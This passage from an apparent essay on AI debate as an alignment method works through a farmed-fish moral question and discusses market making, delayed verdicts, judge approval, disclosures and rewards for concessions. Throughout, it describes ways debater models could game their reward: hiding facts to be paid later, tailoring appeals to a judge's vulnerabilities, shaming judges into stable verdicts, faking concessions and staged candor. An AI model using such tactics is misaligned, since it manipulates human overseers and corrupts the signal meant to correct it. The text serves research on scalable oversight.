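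This gives the trader less reason to use arguments whose effect on the judge soon fades. If a harrowing description of a dying salmon would bring the judge to 0.80 today, but the market maker predicts that she will settle at 0.50 after hearing the reply, the trader earns 0.10. The trader earns 0.20 for the argument about dogs if the market maker predicts that she will settle at 0.60. In Hubinger's proposal, the judge's final view is the one she holds after hearing all the arguments, but an experimenter could also use her view a week later.

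The trader has to be myopic, caring only about the next change in the prediction. A trader that planned ahead could hide an important fact, move the prediction from 0.40 to 0.80, reveal the fact to lower it to 0.30, and then use the argument about dogs to raise it to 0.60. It would earn 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.20, whereas an honest summary of everything would have earned 0.20. Hubinger thinks developers could detect planning beyond the next step more easily than they could check that a debater doesn't plan beyond the current debate. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, also treats myopia as one of the method's main attractions.

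Hubinger describes the stable prediction as an estimate of the judge's reflective equilibrium. Moral philosophers usually use that term for the state in which a person has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. A judge's opinion could stop changing before she reaches that state, because she is stubborn or because the trader has run out of ideas. The predictions also might never settle, if some argument would change her mind whatever answer she held. Hubinger accepts that they could settle on a wrong answer if false arguments convince her more than true ones. He hopes that letting the trader question earlier versions of itself would expose lies, which could help with claims about slaughter methods but not with claims about how much a fish's pain matters.

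One commenter on the proposal points out that market making also requires more of the judge, who has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas in debate she only has to say which argument is better. If she can add only two numbers at a time, two debaters can settle the sum of 1,000 numbers in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the list, as in the dispute about primes. In the simplest version of market making, she would need about 1,000 steps, because she has no reason to trust a claim about half of the list.

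### Getting the later verdict sooner

If the training algorithm needs 1,000 rounds of reward and has to wait a week for the judgments in each round, training takes about 19 years. Judges also drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the kidney study, 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who come back may be more patient or more interested in ethics than those who don't.

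The experimenter could instead train a model to predict judges' later verdicts from the debate and their immediate verdicts. She would collect immediate verdicts on thousands of debates and verdicts from a week later on a few hundred of them. If the model learned that harrowing descriptions lose most of their effect within a week but appeals to consistency don't, it could reward debate 2 more than debate 1 on the day each took place.

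The predictions would probably be least reliable for the judges whose answers change most. When Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict people's choices between kidney patients, their error rate was 5% to 16% higher for participants whose answers and ways of deciding were unstable than for stable participants, and it rose over time for the unstable group.

The debaters could exploit those errors by finding a kind of flattery whose effect fades, if the model's training data has no examples of it fading. To prevent this, the experimenter can keep collecting some real verdicts throughout training. Suppose the model predicts a lasting change of 0.20 for a certain kind of debate, when the real figure is 0.10. She picks one debate in 20 at random, waits the week, and corrects the reward by 20 times the error. In 19 debates A gets 0.20, and in the other it gets 0.20 − 20 × 0.10 = −1.80.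 A's average reward is then 0.10, which matches the real figure. This method makes the reward much noisier, and most of the corrections arrive late.

### What debaters would learn to exploit

Delay penalizes arguments that people forget, whether or not they are good. After a week, a judge may remember a slogan but forget a careful explanation of how one purchase affects the number of fish a farm raises. A debater rewarded for the later verdict would therefore learn to make its arguments memorable. The experimenter can test for this by giving the first judge a plain list of the claims from debate 1 before she answers again. If her credence returns to 0.80, she had probably forgotten something that she still finds convincing. If it stays at 0.50, she has more likely reconsidered the argument and found it less convincing.

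A debater can also make it embarrassing for the judge to change her mind. Debater A could urge her to tell her friends tonight that she has given up farmed fish. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people saw leaders who abandoned a moral position as hypocritical and ineffective. Once the judge has announced her view, she has an extra reason to keep it. That reason has nothing to do with fish, but it will make her later verdict look stable. Experimenters can keep verdicts private and forbid debaters to ask for promises or public statements, but they can't stop her from talking to her friends.

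When judges work in groups, A can also exploit how their judgments are combined. If the reward depends on a majority vote of three, A needs only two of the judges and loses no reward by insulting the third. Averaging the three credences makes the reward depend on every judge. If the reward depends on a confidence-weighted vote, A gains by making the judges who already agree with it more certain, as the single adviser did without making anyone more accurate. If it depends on the group's answer after a discussion, A may need to persuade only a majority, because the other judges could conform. Experimenters can collect private votes before the discussion to see how much of the final agreement came from the debate.

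None of these procedures removes a bias that all the judges share. Waiting a week, for example, won't remove one that comes from a similar upbringing. Adding judges can even make the verdict less reliable. If the question has a right answer and each judge has a 45% chance of finding it, the majority of 101 independent judges is right only about 16% of the time. Recruiting judges from different backgrounds, such as the fishing village and the vegan café, would at least show whether their views converge over the week, though they could converge on the same mistake.

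## Asking whether the judge approves of how her mind was changed

A verdict that lasts a week can still rest on something the judge would object to if she knew about it. To check, the experimenter tells the judge after the verdict how each debater influenced her: what it selected, what it left out, how it framed what it included and what it tailored to her. The judge says whether she approves, and her answer affects the debaters' rewards.

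Suppose the fish judge starts with a credence of 0.40 that buying farmed fish is wrong and ends at 0.65. (The numbers and the details about fish farms are invented.) Most of the change came when debater A described one salmon dying on ice over ten minutes. Every detail was accurate, but she learns from the disclosure that A took the case from the worst of forty farms, left out that thirty of them stun their fish before killing them, and chose suffocation because she had mentioned her childhood asthma. She might not mind, since the salmon did die that way, or she might feel used.

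### Approving of the belief and approving of the process

The judge may be glad that she now thinks buying farmed fish is wrong, but resent how A used her asthma. Or she may think A argued fairly, but wish she had never listened because she liked eating salmon. If the experimenter asks only whether she is happy with how her view changed, her answer could be about the new belief or about how A persuaded her. She would probably judge by the belief and say yes, since people are usually content with what they currently believe. The experimenter should ask about the belief and the process separately.

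Philosophers who write about autonomy make a similar distinction. Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that John Christman began with theories by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin about a person's higher-order attitudes, such as whether she endorses her own desires. Christman added that it also matters how she came to have those desires. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the main condition from Christman's 1991 paper, which is that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman also requires that nothing was inhibiting her self-reflection.

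His condition concerns desires, but an experimenter can apply it to a credence. The fish judge attended to the salmon but not to A passing over thirty-nine other farms, so the experimenter has to ask whether she would have resisted if she had seen that. Not resisting is a lower standard than approving, since most people put up with sales pitches they wouldn't approve of. An experimenter who only wants to rule out abuse could ask, "Would you have stopped this if you had known?"

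She can ask at three times, and each has a drawback:

- **Before the debate**, the judge still has her old view, but she can approve only of general kinds of tactic. Describing the salmon passage to her in enough detail to get her consent would have much the same effect as the passage.
- **During the debate**, she can object while the change is happening, which is closest to Christman's condition. But she hasn't yet heard B's reply, and a warning in the middle of a speech may spoil a good argument as easily as a bad one.
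- **After the verdict**, she can learn everything, but the debate may have changed how she evaluates it.

### Is an accurate description of slaughter manipulative?

A judge might use a theory of manipulation to decide which tactics deserve disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, and notes that philosophers haven't agreed on one. The salmon passage is a hard case for all of these definitions.

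Taken literally, bypassing reason means influencing someone without engaging her deliberation at all, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. A's description doesn't do that, because the judge read it, thought about it and drew a conclusion. A looser definition would count any non-rational influence as manipulation. That would include A's description, but also graphic warnings about smoking and many appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine being on the receiving end. A judge who followed it would have to disapprove of most attempts to make her imagine anything.

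Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the example better, because the judge knew that the passage was upsetting her but not that A had picked that farm out of forty with her asthma in mind. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation targets people's decision-making vulnerabilities, as A did. However, the definition misses tactics that the person can see. If A tells the judge that all her friends will think less of her for buying salmon, she can see exactly what it is doing. The pressure theory covers that case, because A is attaching a social penalty to disagreement, but it hardly applies to the passage about the farm.

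The trickery theory comes from a 1996 paper by Robert Noggle. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account of manipulation, but rejects it. On Noggle's view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it is on something less relevant, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. If the passage leaves the judge thinking that most farms kill salmon this way, A has tricked her, and a record of the thirty other farms proves it.

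Suppose instead that she knows the farm is unusual and is horrified anyway. Whether A tricked her then depends on whether horror is a fitting response to the death of a salmon. Someone who thinks a fish's pain matters as much as a dog's will say it is, and someone who thinks it hardly matters will say A upset her over nothing. They disagree about the fish question itself, so we can't use the theory to decide whether the process was fair without first settling part of what the debate was about.

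Noggle's theory is also hard to apply to an AI system because it depends on what the manipulator is trying to do, while other philosophers ask only whether the resulting belief or emotion is faulty. A debater rewarded in training for swaying judges may produce the salmon passage because similar passages worked before, and may have no opinion about whether the judge's horror is appropriate. The experimenter would do better to look at what the passage contains and how it affects judges.

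The theories are more useful for deciding what to tell the judge than for deciding what she should think of it. She needs to know what A kept hidden, whether A's example was typical, and whether A tried to shame her, all of which somebody can check.

### When the debate changes the standard

Suppose A also argues that only cowards look away from suffering, and the judge comes to believe it. When she later learns that A chose the worst farm to overwhelm her, she approves, because she now thinks people need to be overwhelmed. Her approval is sincere, but it comes from the debate she is supposed to be assessing, so a manipulation that worked well enough would always get her approval.

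*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes AI systems that can change the preferences they are scored by. The usual mathematical model of training by reward uses one fixed function to score everything the system does. In the paper's model, the system's actions can alter the person's cognitive state, including her beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the score depends on that state.

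In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores the exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system earns the score Bob gives at the time of each step, it loses 100 at first but is 100 ahead by the third step. If only his final self's scores count, converting him is worthwhile even in a single step. Approval collected after a debate works like the final self's scores.

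Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers, with a different story, can describe a change that seems desirable. For example, the numbers would fit a student who hates opera until a teacher makes her sit through some. The formal structure doesn't show which changes are corruption and which are education, so the experimenter has to bring in someone's judgement.

She could ask the judge's earlier self, people who took no part in the debate, or both. The table shows how they might answer.

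| How A moved her | Earlier self | Later self | Uninvolved judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed her records from typical farms | Approves | Approves | Approve |
| Asked her to imagine a salmon's life, which she used to think sentimental | Disapproves | Approves | Approve |
| Described the worst farm and convinced her that looking away is cowardly | Disapproves | Approves | Disapprove |

The imaginative exercise and the manipulation both pass if the judge's later self decides, and both fail if her earlier self does. But if the earlier self decides, a judge who starts out thinking that feelings have no place in ethics can never learn otherwise. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns his preferences, serving those preferences will keep him one, and the system will pull him back if he starts to give up those beliefs.

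Serving a person's earlier self can even make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant serving this ambition makes him a poet, but he then dislikes the life.

The uninvolved judges tell the two cases apart, but only because the example assumes they have good sense. Real judges would have their own opinions about fish. The experimenter can reduce the influence of those opinions by hiding which side used the tactic and telling them only that "one debater chose the most distressing of forty true cases and didn't say how typical it was." This wouldn't remove the influence completely, because a panel that wouldn't mind the tactic in a debate about dogs may mind it in a debate about fish. A summary also gives them little idea of what reading the passage was like. Letting them overrule the judge would replace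 her values with theirs.

Requiring approval from both selves resembles a condition that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A system meets it if every version of the person rates what the system does at least as highly as doing nothing. This allows some influence, such as teaching that the person wanted all along, but in Bob's case only doing nothing meets the condition. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a system when preferences change, including this one and one that relies on a single privileged version of the person, such as an idealized self. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

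This caution matters more for some debate tactics than for others. The imaginative exercise works only if the judge revises her standard, so giving her earlier self a veto would block something valuable. Her earlier self can veto hiding the choice of farm without that loss, because A could say "this is the worst of forty farms, and thirty stun their fish" and still describe the salmon. The experimenter can therefore require both selves to approve of any selection, omission or tailoring that A kept hidden, and rely on the later self and the panel to judge open appeals to feeling.

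She can also run a swap test on the approval by showing the judge a matching tactic from the other side, such as B describing the worst-hit family in a village that lost its fish farm. If 80% of judges who ended up agreeing with A approve of the salmon passage but only 45% approve of the passage about the family, much of the approval probably comes from agreeing with A's conclusion.

### People who defend answers they never gave

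All of this assumes that the judge can recognize how she got from one view to another. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles, and others statements about current controversies, such as whether it was wrong to shelter immigrants whom the Swedish government had ordered to leave.

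The questionnaire was rigged to reverse some of its statements after participants had rated them. When a participant turned the page over, a slip of paper carrying those statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly agreed that government surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

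Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. But 69% of participants accepted at least one. Independent raters, who didn't know the original answers, found that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with strong opinions on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but even when the original rating was at the end of the scale, nearly a third went undetected. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no better at noticing.

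Hall and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects a healthy openness on hard questions, and a quick rating on a clipboard may not express a firm conviction. Even so, the fish judge could easily accept a false account of her own reasoning and defend it. An experimenter should record the judge's credence at each stage and show it to her, rather than rely on her memory. The result also weakens the case for consulting the earlier self, whose stated standards may be no firmer than these ratings. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, concedes that some conceptions of autonomy require more self-understanding than most people ever reach.

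The disclosure may change what it is meant to measure. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which the experimenter secretly replaced the option people had chosen with another, which they then came to prefer. Similarly, if the disclosure tells the judge that she found A's argument about dogs convincing, she may start to find it convincing even if she didn't before.

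### What skilled persuasion feels like

In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, most judges failed to notice slanted rhetoric. A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people also miss false claims. It included four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

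The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI systems beat them by a further 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

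The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters'. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words at a time to their 54 and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

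People hardly noticed the difference between true and false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers, and people found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

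Nobody in these experiments saw a disclosure, so the experiments don't show whether one would have changed people's opinion of the process. No opponent disputed the claims either, and the attitude experiments were about policy. Still, approval means little unless somebody has checked the claims first. If the researchers had asked people whether they approved of how the AI had persuaded them, many would presumably have said yes, including some it had misled.

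The follow-up is more encouraging about circularity. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge asked after that long would have mostly returned to her old opinion when she assessed the process, though she might remember little of the debate. As with delayed verdicts, the experimenter could collect late answers for a small sample of debates.

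### A disclosure that someone else writes

The debater that persuaded the judge shouldn't write the account of how it did so. Its opponent has more reason to look for faults, and an auditor paid a flat fee can check what the opponent finds. The judge needs a short account, so it might cover only the passage that influenced her most.

| What the disclosure covers | What the judge reads | Who supplies it |
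|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All the checkable claims are true | Auditor |
| Selection | This was the worst of forty farms in A's sources | Auditor |
| Omission | Thirty of the forty stun their fish | Debater B |
| Framing | A spent half its speech on one salmon | Debater B |
| Tailoring | A wrote about suffocation only when it knew about your asthma | Experimenter |
| Effect | Judges who read the debate without this passage ended at 0.50 on average, and those who read it ended at 0.65 | Experimenter |

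The experimenter tests for the last two items, since neither the debater nor the judge can be trusted to know them. She detects tailoring by changing the description of the judge, as in the test for sycophancy, and comparing A's speeches. She measures the passage's effect by removing it for some randomly chosen judges.

The whole procedure would run as follows:

1. Before the debate, the judge records her credence and marks which kinds of tactic she would accept from either side.
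2. She reads the debate and gives her verdict.
3. She reads the disclosure, to which A may add one sentence of reply.
4. She reports her credence again, and separately says whether she approves of each item.
5. For a sample of debates, uninvolved judges read a version that hides which side used the tactic.

The experimenter shouldn't reward approval by itself, because a debater could get plenty of it by reading out a fish-farming manual. Approval works better as a check on a reward for something else. Suppose the experimenter rewards A for a 0.25 change in the judge's credence, 0.15 of which came from the salmon passage. If the judge disapproves of the passage, the experimenter could withhold the 0.15 and give A 0.10. But A would have received 0.10 without the passage, so it loses nothing by including it.

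A penalty fixes this if it is large enough. Let *g* be what a tactic gains, *d* the probability that the judge disapproves of it, and *k* the penalty as a multiple of *g*. The tactic's expected value to A is

(1 − *d*)*g* − *dkg*,

which is negative only if *k* is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*. If judges disapprove of passages like this one a quarter of the time, *k* has to be more than 3, so the penalty for the salmon passage must exceed 0.45. That is nearly twice what A earned from the whole debate, and it would be a harsh result if the judge had misunderstood the disclosure. Better disclosures, which raise *d* for bad tactics, allow smaller penalties.

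### How debaters could game the disclosure

If the game stays zero-sum, B gains from A's penalties and will learn to make innocent passages sound sinister. It could describe any concrete example as "singling out one emotional case." The experimenter can penalize B for accusations that the auditor rejects, but the auditor will find it easier to reject a false statement about forty farms than a slanted description of a fair passage.

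A could use its one-sentence reply to seem candid by confessing to something harmless. It could also prepare the judge during the debate by telling her that only people afraid of the truth complain about how they heard it. A ban on discussing the disclosure would stop crude attempts at this. Her answers from step 1 help with subtler ones, because they show whether her standard changed along with her credence.

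A debater can also escape scrutiny by making many claims. If it makes 37, the auditor has far more to check, and a complete disclosure would be too long to read. Limiting the length of speeches prevents this.

Over many rounds, training would also favor tactics that don't appear on the list. The salmon passage is easy to object to because anyone can describe what A did. A slight change in rhythm or in the order of the examples might sway judges just as much but seem insignificant when disclosed. Removing passages at random would still show that something had an effect, but the judge would have little to approve or disapprove of.

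Finally, the judge may approve of whatever she reads. To check, the experimenter can occasionally give her a false disclosure saying that A knew nothing about her and that the argument about dogs was the main reason she changed her mind. The experimenter can then explain the deception afterwards, as Hall and colleagues did. If judges approve of the false account and the true one equally often, their approval shouldn't change anyone's reward.

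## Rewarding concessions and fair statements of the other side

Without the disclosure someone wrote for her, the fish judge would not have learned that thirty of the forty farms stun their fish. Debater A could have told her during the debate, but it had no incentive to. An experimenter could create that incentive by rewarding debaters for admitting the other side's true points and for stating the opposing case fairly. Debaters scored on argument quality already get credit for answering an objection, but not for admitting that it is right.

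### What an admission costs

Suppose A wins half its debates about farmed fish. It knows of studies that cast doubt on whether fish feel pain, and if it mentions them, its chance of winning falls to 0.42. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1. (All the numbers about fish are again invented.)

| What A does | Chance of winning | Average reward, winning only | With 0.10 for the admission | With 0.20 for the admission |
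|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admits the doubt | 0.42 | −0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 |

If an admission lowers A's chance of winning by *x*, it lowers A's average reward by 2*x*, so the bonus for an admission has to be more than 2*x*. Here, that means more than 0.16, or more than 0.32 if the judge notices only half of A's admissions.

Keeping quiet is risky too, because B may bring up the studies itself. Suppose A then looks evasive and its chance of winning drops to 0.38. If B mentions the studies with probability *b*, A's chance of winning when it keeps quiet is 0.50 − 0.12*b*. This is lower than the 0.42 it would have by disclosing them whenever *b* is more than two thirds. A strong opponent can therefore give A reason to disclose the studies even without a reward. The reward matters most for points that B would miss, because the judge would otherwise never hear them.

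A fixed bonus of 0.20 is too small for an admission that reduces A's reward by 0.30, and unnecessary for one that doesn't reduce it at all. The experimenter could instead measure the reduction by deleting the admission for some randomly chosen judges, as she did with the salmon passage, and give A a bonus of that amount plus a small margin. If this bonus is added to the ordinary reward, the game is no longer zero-sum and the debaters could trade admissions.

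### Concession, charity and steelman

A concession is an admission that a point against your own side is true. Charity means interpreting someone's words in the most reasonable way they allow. A steelman is the strongest fair statement of a position you oppose, and it may be stronger than anything the other side has said.

Suppose debater B says that fish don't feel pain the way people do. Debater A reads this charitably if it takes B to mean that fish pain may be simpler or duller than ours, and uncharitably if it takes B to mean that fish feel nothing. A steelmans B if it adds the best reason to think that duller pain matters less. A concedes something only if it says that B has a point, so it could steelman B well and still reject every premise.

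Concessions and fair statements of the other side need separate tests. A concession by debater A should be specific enough for debater B to quote in its next speech, and significant enough that judges who read it end up further from A's conclusion than judges who don't. Debater A also has to stand by it. If A says in its first speech that fish pain is uncertain and in its third that it is certain, judges shouldn't count the first statement as a concession.

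To test whether debater A interpreted debater B charitably, the experimenter can show B's speech to a few readers who haven't seen A's reply and ask them what B meant. If most of them give a more reasonable interpretation than the claim A attacked, A has failed the test.

A steelman of a view passes if people who hold that view accept it as a good statement of what they think or can't tell it from one of their own.

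### Passing for the other side

In a post on Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to run the second version of that test. The economist Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan suggested settling the matter with an "ideological Turing test", named after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

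The experimenter could collect five defenses of buying farmed fish, written by people who believe them, add one by debater A, and ask 60 readers who share the view to pick the one that wasn't written by a believer. If readers can't tell the difference, about 10 will pick A's by chance, and more than 15 would be unlikely. If 25 pick A's, something in it distinguished it from the others.

The result may reflect only tone. When the libertarian writer Ilya Somin tried to pass as a liberal, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he said this was partly because his readers already knew his politics and partly because he had used little aggressive rhetoric. A language model may instead pass by putting a thin argument in the right tone. To reduce the effect of style, the experimenter could have another model rewrite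 all six defenses in the same plain prose, then ask the readers how well each one states their reasons. A would pass if its rating fell within the range of the five real ones.

Caplan also thought that when people can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be right. That inference doesn't apply to a debater with an assigned side, because it would reject whichever position the experimenter told it to.

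The simpler test is to ask the opponent. A commenter on another Econlib post (2011) describes debates in which a speaker's opponent has to restate her position to her satisfaction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a fuller procedure in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that she wishes she had put it that way.
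2. List what you agree on, especially anything that most people don't already accept.
3. Say what you have learned from her.
4. Only then criticize.

Rapoport's rules put the steelman first, then the concessions, then the attack. This order helps because a debater that has already chosen its attack has a reason to restate its opponent's view in whatever form the attack defeats. But the steps before the attack use up words. If debater A has 300 words and uses 150 on B's case, it has half as many left for its own argument as an opponent that ignores the rules, so the experimenter should give both debaters a separate word allowance for these steps. When both sides write at the same time, these steps also have to wait until the second round.

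### How Ethics Bowl judges score fairness

Ethics Bowl is a competition in which teams of students discuss moral cases. Its judges already do something close to what the fish experimenter wants, since they score ethical arguments without an answer key. The Association for Practical and Professional Ethics runs the American college competition. According to the rules from APPE (2025), half a match goes like this:

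1. A moderator asks a question about a case that both teams have studied. The presenting team confers for two minutes and speaks for up to ten.
2. The other team confers for one minute and comments for up to five, or six in elimination rounds.
3. The presenting team confers for one minute and replies for up to five.
4. The judges question the presenting team for ten minutes.

The teams then swap roles and discuss a different case. The high school competition has shorter speeches and divides its points differently, according to the National High School Ethics Bowl's *Match Scoring Criteria* (2025). The table shows the maximum points one judge can give a team.

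| What judges score | College | High school |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the presentation | 10 | 5 |
| Ethical analysis | 10 | 5 |
| Consideration of other viewpoints | 10 | 5 |
| Commentary on the other team | 10 | 10 |
| Response to commentary | 10 | 10 |
| Answers to judges' questions | 10 | 20 |
| Respectful dialogue | Not counted | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

To earn full marks for considering other viewpoints under APPE's *Guide to Scoring* (2026), a team should show that it appreciates their merits and respond to them thoughtfully, not just list them. Commentary should show a good-faith effort to understand the other team's presentation accurately and should separate the most pressing issues from the peripheral ones. The University of Alaska Anchorage scoresheet asks judges more explicitly whether the commentary gave "a fair and accurate representation" of that team's argument. Judges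 aren't supposed to mark a team down because they disagree with it.

Ethics Bowl teams don't have to take opposite sides. National High School Ethics Bowl's *How Ethics Bowl Works* explains that students develop their own views because the cases allow many kinds of reasonable disagreement, and that a team may responsibly change its mind during a match. If the commenting team agrees with the presentation, it can offer a better reason or point out an omission. Teammates may already have disagreed while preparing, since The Philosophers' Magazine's *Reflections on the Intercollegiate Ethics Bowl* says it is virtually impossible for all of a team's members to agree fully on every case.

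An AI experimenter could let B agree with A in the same way, but that would be riskier because two copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. Assigning sides at least guarantees that one copy looks for the other's mistakes. The experimenter could keep the assigned sides and borrow only the scoring.

The scoring doesn't remove the incentive to win. In college matches, the team that leads on the most judges' scoresheets wins, so a comment that helps the presenting team improve its answer may also help it win. Judges give separate "spirit points" for civility. These don't affect the result at the national competition, but they count under APPE's *Ohio River Valley Regional Rules* (2026), where they appear to make up 15 of the 195 points available in a match. Civility is also easier to fake than fairness, because a team can be polite while misstating an argument.

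Evidence that Ethics Bowl changes how people think is preliminary. *The virtues of Ethics Bowl*, by Vazquez and Prinzing, describes a pilot study with high school participants in April 2022. National High School Ethics Bowl's *New Paper Considers The Educational Value and Impact of NHSEB* quotes their conclusion that early data suggest Ethics Bowl effectively cultivates good intellectual and civic traits. Vazquez is director of outreach at the Parr Center for Ethics, which has hosted the national championship, so he has a stake in the results. Students who sign up may also already be unusually open-minded. The Parr Center's *Center Partners with APPE for New Ethics Bowl Study* (2023) describes a better design for college students, with four surveys at three-week intervals and a control group of nonparticipants. But even a clear improvement in students' traits wouldn't show how much the points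 for fairness contributed.

There also seem to be no published figures on how much the judges agree. Organizers could easily calculate some, since three judges usually score each match and aren't allowed to discuss its merits when they confer about their questions. The annotators who scored short written arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues often disagreed, so an experimenter should measure agreement on a scoresheet like this before training anything on it.

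### Three admissions about fish pain

As before, the fish judge's credence that farmed fish suffer starts at 0.80, and her credence in "wrong" is always half of that. Suppose A's reward is the change in her credence in "wrong". If A makes a true and specific concession, it also gets back the reward it lost by conceding, plus 0.02. The table shows three things A might say about fish pain.

| A's admission | Her credence that fish suffer | Her credence in "wrong" | Payment to A | Net effect on A |
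|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Studies of fish pain conflict, and if fish feel nothing, my case fails." | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.07 | +0.02 |
| "Thoughtful people disagree about fish." | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| "No study has ever found evidence that fish feel pain." | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.15 |

The first admission is specific, and A loses 0.05 for making it. The second sounds generous, but B can't use it and the judge doesn't change her mind.

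The third is false, and it would earn the largest payment, 0.17, if the experimenter based payments only on cost. B normally exposes A's false claims but has no reason to correct one that helps its own side, so an auditor has to do it, and needs to find only one study. If the auditor catches the falsehood with probability *d*, A's expected gain is 0.17(1 − *d*) − 0.15. This is negative once *d* exceeds about 0.12, so the auditor doesn't have to be very good. But the judge should hear the correction before she gives her verdict, or she will leave the debate misinformed.

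Judges should also score B's answer to the first admission. If B says "A now admits that fish feel nothing", it fails the test for charity, because A said only that the studies conflict. B could fairly say that A's case depends on an unsettled question. To steelman A, B could add that a 0.70 chance of serious suffering may be too much to risk for a dinner. A never said that, but many people who avoid farmed fish would probably recognize it as their view.

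### Cheap candor and staged candor

A debater whose reward for every concession exceeds the support it loses will look for harmless ones, such as that salmon is nutritious. The experimenter can refuse to reward any concession that lowers judges' credence in A's position by less than, say, 0.03, and measure several small ones together so that A can't split one admission into five. But measuring such small effects takes many judges. If their final credences typically vary by 0.15, she needs about 72 judges who read the concession and 72 who don't before a difference of 0.05 is twice its standard error. In practice she would measure the effects of some concessions and train a model to predict the effects of the rest. The amount of support a concession loses is also an imperfect sign of its relevance. A might lose support by admitting that some campaigners against fish farming are rude, which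 has nothing to do with whether buying fish is wrong.

Other admissions help the speaker. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of experiments comparing one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with two-sided messages, which discuss them. Across 42 studies, messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more persuasive on average than one-sided ones, with a mean correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive on average, with a correlation of −0.05. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found the same pattern.

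Both effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54% of readers and persuading 46%. These messages also were not part of a debate, where B could quote an admission back at A. But the pattern suggests that a debater trained only to win would already learn to raise objections it can refute, and that judges need to reward the concessions it makes without a rebuttal.

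The 2002 paper treats the result as good news, because responsible arguers don't usually have to sacrifice persuasiveness. Stating a conclusion explicitly, naming sources and spelling out one's reasons also made messages slightly more persuasive on average. Being more persuasive by answering an objection is fair if A answers the best one. But A could pick a weak objection and falsely claim to have once believed it, saying, "I used to think fish were too simple to suffer, until I looked at the evidence." The judge may trust A more because of this invented change of heart.

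To avoid rewarding staged candor, the experimenter can measure the combined effect of an admission and its rebuttal. If together they help A, then A has already benefited and gets no extra reward. B can also name the strongest true objection to A's position, so that the judge sees whether A answered that one or an easier one.

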